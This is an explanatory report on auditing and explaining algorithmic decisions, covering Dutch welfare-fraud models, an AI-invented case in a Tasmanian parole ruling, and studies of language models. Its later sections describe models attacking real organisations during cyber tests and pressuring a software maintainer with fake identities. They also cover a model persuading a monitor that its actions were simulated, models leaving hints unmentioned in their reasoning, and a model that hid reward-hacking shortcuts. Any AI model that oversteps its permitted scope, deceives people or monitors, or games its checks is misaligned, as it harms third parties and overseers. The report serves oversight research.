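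One objection is that some black boxes perform better. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and others that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Epic's sepsis model seems to support this, because its second version is less readable than the first but did better in all four health systems that compared them. Rudin could reply that nobody had tested it against the best readable model one could build from the same data. Another problem, raised in *No silver bullet*, is that there is no rigorous definition of a readable model. A rule that depends on such a definition would be hard to enforce against a developer who offered a model with 4,000 readable terms.

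Even the three rules would not reveal whether the police arrest some people more readily than others for the same conduct.

### Planting faults to see who finds them

If explanations could expose an unsuspected fault in an opaque model, there would be less reason to insist on readable models. Rudin mentions a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. She thinks that even an explanation would have revealed this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested that kind of claim by planting faults themselves in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

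The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one category of the training images, they added a cue unrelated to the task, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other categories. They classed the model as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of those images to the category with the cue, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

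Heat maps of a faulty model highlighted the tag if the examiner chose an image with the tag on it, but they were unreliable for the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when a normal model didn't use it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a fault. A method called concept activation, which measures how much an output depends on a feature that the examiner names, was less prone to false alarms, but it can't find a feature that nobody has thought to name.

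The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that recognises dog breeds. Among people who did not know about the planted cues, those who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. Those who saw any one of three types of explanation gave it a median of 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. Even among people who had heard about possible cues, only those who saw concept activation explanations leaned against recommending the model, with a median of 2.

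*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and suggests that some of them may reveal unknown cues after all. Such a score indicates whether an explanation contains a clue, but a person would still have to notice it. The pneumonia researchers had an easier task because they did not need to suspect asthma in advance. Its graph was on the list with all the others.

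### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if it looks suspicious. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those they did investigate, and avoid repeating the discrimination of the childcare benefits scandal.

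They chose an explainable boosting machine, which, like the later pneumonia model, is a sum of graphs. It had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city took almost every precaution that experts on responsible AI recommend. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, wrote instructions to discourage staff from trusting the model too much, and got approval from its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte. It also described the model in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms. In that entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city claimed that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics,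 and that it was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate, so fewer people would face unnecessary checks.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, got the code and several versions of the model through a public records request and analysed how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| First model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
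| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Among applicants whose applications were in order, the model flagged 44% of non-Dutch people and 26% of Dutch people. By that measure, it was biased against non-Dutch people. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so by the false discovery rate the model was biased against Dutch people.

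Both results can be true because the two groups had different base rates. The published percentages imply that, according to the label, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch applicants deserved investigation. Out of 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 18 of the 40 whose applications were in order and rightly flagged 35 of the other 60. Out of 100 Dutch applicants, it wrongly flagged 14 of 53 and rightly flagged 21 of 47. A larger share of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were correct because more of those applicants deserved investigation.

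This assumes that the labels were right. They came from past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective judgement. If staff had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of those 35 flags counted as correct were wrong too, and the false discovery rate may not really have been lower.

The city had to choose a measure, because an imperfect model cannot equalise all of them across groups when base rates differ. Suppose developers adjusted the model so that, in each group, it wrongly flagged 30% of the people whose applications were in order and caught half of the real errors. With base rates unchanged, the false discovery rate would be 29% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch ones, and the gap would grow from 6 points to about 12. Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who are wrongly flagged, because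 it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

### Correcting the bias, and the pilot

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The caseworkers' existing process was biased too, but mostly against women and Dutch nationals.

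The developers responded by reweighting the past investigations, which changed how much each one counted in training. In an invented example, investigators found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. The developers could count each non-Western applicant with a problem as 0.83 of a person and each one without as 1.25, then swap the two weights for Western applicants. Each group would then count as 50 people with problems and 50 without, so inputs that merely stand in for nationality would not help the model predict problems.

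On the test applications, this removed almost all of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. Lighthouse Reports found that it also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. City tests suggested that the model was now 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in 2023. (The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced the end of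 the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

One reason for the extra investigations is that the training data did not resemble the applicants. More than half of the 3,400 past investigations in the data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. If scores were accurate probabilities in a population where half the people deserved investigation, an applicant at the threshold of 0.56 would have a 56% chance of deserving it. In a population where only 7% deserve it, the same evidence would imply a chance of about 9%.

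Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of investigations by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five.

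Choosing a readable model seems to have made little difference in any of this. The graphs showed how each input changed the score, but they could not show on their own whether the model wrongly flagged more women than men, because that also depended on who applied and which applications turned out to be in order. Officials discovered the problem by checking outcomes. They could have anticipated the mismatch from the documentation, which gave the make-up of the training data. The pilot protected later applicants because the results reached an official who could stop the project. Some of the people wrongly flagged during the pilot, however, may have actually been investigated.

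The register entry for Smart Check is partly out of date. The city last edited it in September 2025, nearly two years after Groot Wassink's announcement. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims that the model is fairer and more effective than staff.

### Whether to try again

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a decision, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whose judgements the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city has promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

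Their argument is strong if the alternative is to keep the existing process. It is weaker as a defence of this model, which was no better than the caseworkers at finding errors and led to more investigations.

Others thought the city should never have started. The Participation Council, a 15-member body that represents people on welfare, got the developers to drop some inputs, including age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone was "disproportionate". One of its members, Anke van der Vliet, agrees that the caseworkers' process also discriminates and says the council had always said so. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could pass separate tests for women and for migrants and still treat migrant women unfairly. De Zwart's deeper objection,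 which better accuracy would not answer, is that past data cannot justify suspicion of a particular person. De Zwart suggests that the city build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report on the subject for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, takes a position between the two. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, a fairness test can measure how much more often a model selects one group than another, but not whether the difference is justified. Weerts has some sympathy with Amnesty International's view that the Dutch government should perhaps stop using such models altogether. She still thinks a careful project could succeed in some cases, but doubts it would be worth the expense.

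### Taking Rotterdam's model apart

Rotterdam was much less careful. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the help of the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those ranked highest. With 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, the model was too complex for anyone to follow its calculation by reading it. The inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

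Rotterdam's developers had written a script that checked whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the riskiest tenth. The city's handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script. Officials suspended the model in 2021, four years after they started using it. They say they did so because similar internal assessments had found bias that they couldn't remove.

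Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the system. The city handed over the code and the trained model but refused to share the training data for privacy reasons. It sent charts of each input instead, and the chart files accidentally contained the data, without names or addresses.

The journalists could then run experiments on the model. To isolate the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone in the first to a man and everyone in the second to a woman, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to land in the riskiest tenth. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as those with good Dutch. The journalists also tested combinations of characteristics, based partly on interviews with people who had been investigated. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man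 to be flagged.

They also found that the training data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age affected the scores more than any other input, and younger people got higher scores, which marked them as more suspicious.

But the journalists could not calculate false positive or false discovery rates for each group, like those for Amsterdam, because the city withheld the labels showing which people had broken the rules. They could establish that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether investigators found more violations among women. Even with the labels, they would have had to allow for how investigators chose their cases, since some came from anonymous tips or from campaigns aimed at particular groups.

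According to rough figures in the city's internal reports, the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, whether deliberately or not. If that share was about 32% among the people the model flagged, roughly two thirds of them had broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

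So outsiders learned a lot about a model that nobody could read, because they could run it as often as they liked and knew which inputs to change. Rotterdam could have run the same tests in 2017. The journalists published their results in 2023, nearly two years after the city stopped using the model.

### How much an examiner needs to see

Outside auditors of private AI systems most often get black-box access, which lets them choose inputs and see only the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this with white-box access, which lets auditors see all the internals and retrain the model. Grey-box access gives part of that. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, details of how people use the system and results of internal tests.

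Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access can try just a tiny share of possible inputs and will probably miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who can inspect the model's internals can search for rare failures more efficiently. They also describe ways to limit leaks, such as having auditors work in a secure room or run their tests on a model they cannot copy.

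Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, agree that black-box access is not always enough, but they consider it the minimum auditors need and think full access is often unnecessary. They compare testing the finished model to crash-testing a car, because both give direct evidence of how the product behaves. The training data and method are weaker evidence, in their view, because developers can get quite different models from the same data. A black-box test also works for any type of model and exposes fewer trade secrets.

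Inspecting a whole model reveals nothing about its developers' reasoning. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emotional reaction to a post five times the weight of a "like". This promoted posts that made people angry, and Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An early audit of the formula would have shown the weight, though not the reason for it, and might have led the company to reconsider.

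The Rotterdam investigation partly supports both sides. The journalists changed inputs and compared scores, which is a black-box test, but they knew what to test because they had the list of inputs and the training data. Neither querying the model nor having access to its internals could make up for the missing outcome records, which also raise the most serious privacy concerns.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes Amsterdam's compromise. The journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real records, and the city sent back only totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship, so the journalists could not use them to answer de Zwart's question about migrant women.

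Totals may still be more useful than a degraded copy of the individual records. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor only had to measure whether a model treated groups differently, one of the simplest tasks in auditing. When the data holder removed or altered details in individual records to protect privacy, the error in the auditor's estimates could rise sharply. Small amounts of random noise do less damage to totals, because one person's record barely changes them. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation could appear cooperative by handing over poor data that in effect hides the disparities its model causes.

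Even good data may leave the result uncertain, and someone then has to decide whether to presume that the model is fair. Cen and Alur compare this to the burden of proof in a trial. If an auditor presumes that a model is fair until the evidence shows otherwise, a 22% gap in a pilot of 1,600 applications might not be enough to find it unfair. Amsterdam presumed the opposite. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, so the city stopped using it.

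## Reading the reasoning and internals of language models

Unlike the models described so far, which produce scores, matches or categories, language models produce text, which an operator can paste into a report or a legal argument about somebody else. Developers also build agents by connecting language models to tools that let them run programs, send messages or change files. Errors in the text or in an agent's actions can affect people who have never used the model. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may help people notice when a model is going wrong.

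### Invented cases in a parole file

Susan Neill-Fraser served 13 years in prison in Tasmania for murdering her partner before getting parole in October 2022. She has always said she is innocent. In December 2024 the state's parole board barred her from telling the media, directly or indirectly, that she was innocent, and widened the ban in May 2025, according to Pulse Tasmania's *Parole board lifts media gag order on convicted murderer Susan Neill-Fraser*. The board said it wanted to spare the victim's family and friends further distress.

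The board relied on a "rationale document" written by its secretary, which cited earlier cases to support the ban. The Queenslander's *Murderer's 'gag order' lifted after AI error discovered* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Tasmania heard that those cases did not exist. The document's examples of similar conditions elsewhere were "AI hallucinations", meaning a language model had made them up. An invented case can look just like a real one, with plausible parties, a court and a year.

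Anyone could have found this fault without understanding the model, by looking up the cases and discovering that they were missing. The board had the document, and apparently nobody checked. *AI injustice* (Banks, 2026) cites the legal academic Felicity Bell on "verification drift", in which busy people check AI-generated material less and less carefully as it keeps turning out to be useful.

Neill-Fraser had good reason to check the citations, but she did not have the document. James reports in *Battle for documents in killer's parole challenge* that her lawyers asked the court for the papers the board had used, and that the board's lawyer said he could not see their relevance. Her challenge began in April 2025. The board withdrew the condition in August 2026, about 20 months after first imposing it, and Justice Stephen Estcourt formally lifted it in September. According to The Point's *Fake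 AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser*, he found that the board had denied her procedural fairness and that the condition was legally unreasonable and created uncertainty. Those grounds go beyond the invented cases, so the board might have imposed the ban even without those cases.

The Tasmanian government has since hired the firm KordaMentha to review the board. Carolino (2026), in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*, reports that the review will cover any other inaccurate AI-generated material the board received.

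### Tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a language model, developers test how well it can attack computer systems to learn what safeguards it needs. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. In 2026, several of these exercises led to attacks on real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases involving the company's Claude models. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of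 code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one of them to reach a security company's database. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, describes a similar episode. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the models went outside the exercise and took actions that targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

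Anthropic and AISI had logs of these runs, including what the models had written as they worked.

| Incident | When it happened | When staff read the logs | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | OpenAI's report of a similar incident |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August | Collecting logs for an outside review |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | An alert about network traffic |

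Some of Anthropic's logs had therefore gone unread for months. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its alert, but nobody had set up monitoring for the exercise itself. The alert came from general security monitoring, which had flagged unusual data leaving a test system. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), AISI then scanned about 40,000 older test logs for similar behaviour.

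A person reading along would have had time to step in, because each of Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work. At about the 82nd of its 1,881 actions, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it published the software at around the 1,400th. The warning was even clearer with Opus 4.7, which wrote in all four of its runs that the target was real, and none of those runs stopped for that reason.

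Someone reading the reasoning from the Mythos 5 run might not have recognised the danger. After its remark about a real attack, the model concluded that it was in a simulation and kept describing its surroundings that way. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the logs. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another automated monitor, which reads the written reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, caught the other incidents but missed this one because it accepted the model's account that nothing was real.

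Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, partly because the models had described the real internet as a simulation. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also conceded that it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote.

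For the September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million logs for signs of internet access, more than people could realistically read. A Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million logs that the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. But a language model that reads another model's reasoning can be misled by it, as the monitor was.

### What written reasoning can leave out

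Written reasoning is also called a chain of thought. A language model calculates each new word, or part of a word, from all the text so far, including the question, the operator's instructions and whatever the model has already written. The written steps can therefore help the model reach its answer, as when it writes down an intermediate result in a long multiplication and uses it later. But the question also affects the final answer directly, so something in the question can push the model towards an answer without appearing in the written steps. Developers who reward a model in training only for correct answers give it no particular incentive to mention every influence.

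Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested how often 11 leading models mention hints that could influence their answers. Each model answered multiple-choice exam questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a tag marking that answer as verified, and another was a remark that a user who is usually correct had chosen it. Mehta varied the instructions and used a program to search the responses for words suggesting that the model had mentioned the hint.

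| Instructions to the model | Trials | Hint mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 1,908 | 20.7% |
| The same, plus a notice that researchers are monitoring the reasoning | 1,911 | 21.8% |
| The same as the first, plus an order to look for hints and report them | 1,969 | 100% |

Under the first instruction, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluding a model with only 57 trials in total.

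Ordering models to report hints, the remedy that the last row suggests, also produces false reports. When Mehta gave that order with questions that contained no hint, the models reported one in 68% of 220 trials. In a wider test with seven kinds of hint, they mentioned real ones 85% to 90% of the time. If one question in ten contained a hint, those rates would mean that about 87% of the reports were false, for the same reason that most fraud flags are wrong when fraud is rare. The order also seems to have made the answers worse. In a further test, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of answers that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so some of that change may reflect harder questions.

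The 20.7% figure, however, overstates the problem, because it counts the hints that models mentioned rather than the hints that changed their answers. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly said what GDP stands for without mentioning a tag that endorsed a wrong answer, and that omission hardly hid an influence. By Mehta's totals, models that were not ordered to report hints left the hint unmentioned in 3,008 trials and chose the answer it pointed to in 382 of them, or 13%. The hint may have influenced those 382 answers, but models would have given some of the same wrong answers without it.

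Mehta concludes that models notice hints and choose not to report them, because when asked afterwards they said they had noticed the hint 99.4% of the time. This is weak evidence because the follow-up question specifically mentioned hints and suggested answers, and the models readily reported hints that were not there. Mehta acknowledges that the wording may have inflated the figure and that nobody checked the word search by hand. The search also covered only the responses paying customers receive, which for some models may not include the full reasoning.

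Even so, the study gives operators good reason not to assume that a factor had no influence if the model's reasoning leaves it out. Of the seven kinds of hint, models most often followed the one that cited a user's opinion (45.5% of the time), and they mentioned it in fewer than half of the trials. If a caseworker tells a model that she suspects fraud before asking for its assessment, the model may therefore repeat her suspicion and give reasons that do not mention it. She may not notice, since radiologists who read a model's written reasoning accepted its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

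Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a good grade without doing the task as intended, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes. After the mistake, mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

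Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it, and both score equally well. A developer who counted only open mentions would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode was an accident in a single run, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

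### Rerunning a model and recording its internals

A developer can test whether a model's stated reason is the real one by changing the circumstances and running the model again. If Mythos 5 went ahead because of signs that it was in a simulation, strong signs of the real internet should have made it stop. Anthropic edited the text leading up to the point where the model was about to settle on its plan, making it clearer that the internet was real, and restarted the model from there. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs.

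Anthropic also showed the model's evidence, one piece at a time, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the log. The copies rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, so inability does not explain why it dismissed them in its reasoning.

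Such reruns also changed Anthropic's view of the unreleased research model. In July the company was somewhat optimistic because this model had stopped when it concluded that its target was real. When restarted from points in the same log, the model usually kept attacking, which suggests that it had stopped partly by luck.

Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model. They typically go through four steps:

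1. They run the model on a piece of text. The model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, and many layers of calculation then change that list. The numbers at each layer are called activations.
2. They save the activations at the points that interest them, for instance just before the model writes that its surroundings are simulated.
3. They compare the saved numbers with patterns whose meaning they have some evidence for.
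4. They change a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Without this step, they know only that the pattern was present, which does not prove that it affected the output.

One of Anthropic's tools for the third step measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes just before a particular word. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average is (0.9, 0.1) before "real" and (0.1, 0.9) before "fake", and the saved activation is (0.8, 0.3). A simple measure of resemblance multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. This gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75 for "real" and 0.35 for "fake", so the activation is closer to "real", even if the model is about to write "fake".

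Another tool describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary language. These descriptions are easier to read than single-word scores, but the tool can make things up, so Anthropic gives more weight to a finding when both tools point to similar concepts. For Mythos 5, the tools gave only weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. Anthropic got this modest result after the attacks, with complete access to its own model. It says it still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than these tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting such text.

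### Audits before release

Examining a model's internals would be more useful if it revealed a fault before anyone used the model for a real task. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by planting a fault, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with X-rays. During training, developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, including an invented tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The model then added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams who did not know about this objective had to find out what was wrong.

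Three of the teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, testing the model's behaviour and looking for meaningful patterns in its activations. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies, and it failed. This supports the argument by Casper and colleagues that auditors need more than black-box access. But there were only four teams, and they knew there was something to find. The successful teams also had access to both the internals and the training data, so comparing the teams cannot show which kind of access accounts for their success.

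An audit can miss a fault that appears only in a situation the auditors did not think to create. Anthropic had full access to its models, but its assessments before release gave no warning of misconduct as serious as the Mythos 5 incident. They had recorded milder examples, such as Claude Fable 5 fixing prices in a simulated business and writing justifications for it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. But Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

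Anthropic has since built such an exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. This makes the 30% hard to interpret. A safe test has to be a simulation, and the more accurately a model recognises one, the less the test shows about what it would do elsewhere.

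Anthropic also searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. Adding more training aimed at good conduct reduced the problem, so a developer may be able to lessen a fault without knowing where it came from. A warning before release helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 even though some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off.

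### What customers and affected people can see

Nearly all the evidence about the Claude incidents came from material that only a developer normally has. Anthropic could read the complete logs, restart the models from any point, record their activations and search their training data. It has published one full log, from the Mythos 5 run, and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. It has also agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, see more logs and interview staff, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent.

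A paying customer gets a model's answers and, depending on the developer, its written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or neither. Customers can ask follow-up questions, but the replies are only more text from the same model. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 partway through its log, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that the operators would not see its reply. A customer with only one reply would not know how much it depended on the question's wording. Someone who downloads an open model can also record its activations, but usually doesn't get the training data. Most customers have about the same access as the team that failed to find the planted objective.

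Affected people generally see even less. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report did not notice the intrusion until Anthropic told them, and it had not yet managed to reach the third when it published the report. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive saw only the proposed code and the messages urging its approval, but refused the code on that evidence. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

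Neill-Fraser could not even see the document that contained the error. Banks argues that public bodies should keep an open record of how they use AI in decisions that affect people's rights, so that nobody has to work it out afterwards. She would have learned from such a record that a language model was involved, but she would still have needed the document. If her lawyers had received the list of cases in December 2024, they could have looked up the cases and told the board that they did not exist.

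## What the law lets affected people and regulators see

Neill-Fraser's lawyers had to ask a court for the papers behind the ban on her. People in the European Union can demand some such information without suing, and other rules there and in the United States give it to regulators, job applicants or doctors. Most of these rules are too new or too weakly enforced to have prevented much harm. The clearest example of disclosure exposing a fault comes from a lawsuit in Arkansas, where disabled people had already lost hours of care before the fault was found.

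### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over decisions that seriously affect them and that a computer makes alone. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", have a human review the decision, and contest it. Companies are supposed to mention such decisions when they collect people's data, but few people have a reason to ask for details until a decision goes against them.

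Using the right can take years, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) illustrates. A mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the courts call CK, a contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain, and the firm objected that it had to protect a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the firm had told CK too little. The firm had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it. The city thought the firm had said enough, although the firm had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

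CK went back to court, where the judges noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, even though the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert said the firm should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, because one score is not enough to check an explanation. Suppose a firm tells a customer that it weights three factors equally and that she got 50, 70 and 90 points on them, for a score of 70. A rule that used only the second factor would also give her 70. But if another customer got 90, 50 and 70 points and scored 50, the firm could not be weighting the factors equally.

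The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation, in plain and concise language, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. A complex formula would not satisfy the requirement, nor would a detailed description of every step.

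A person who has actually lived there for six years could spot that error immediately. But the explanation would not show whether time at an address is related to paying a phone bill, or whether the firm was telling the truth. To address this, the court ruled that a firm that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the affected person can see. Austria's rule, which generally denies access when it would reveal trade secrets, is therefore incompatible with EU law.

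An earlier ruling extended the duty to explain to more companies. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer. That would make it harder for a scoring firm to argue, as SafeRent did in Mary Louis's case, that the landlord made the decision. But the right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help someone whose file was flagged by a model and then properly reviewed by an official.

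The right has led to five years of litigation over what CK is allowed to know, but it could not have got her the phone contract when she applied.

### The AI Act, mostly postponed

The EU's AI Act is designed to give people information earlier. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Developers must give operators instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Operators must assign this oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it.

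Public bodies, and some private operators such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the system's effects on people's rights before first using it, and must send the results to a regulator. Affected people have a right to know that such a system is helping to decide their case, and can ask the operator to explain the system's part in the decision.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the European Union published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the position in December 2026 for stand-alone systems. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

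| Duty | Who gets the information or power | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Operator | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight | Operator's staff | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessment of effects on rights | Operator and regulator | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice that a high-risk system is involved | Affected person | 2 December 2027 |
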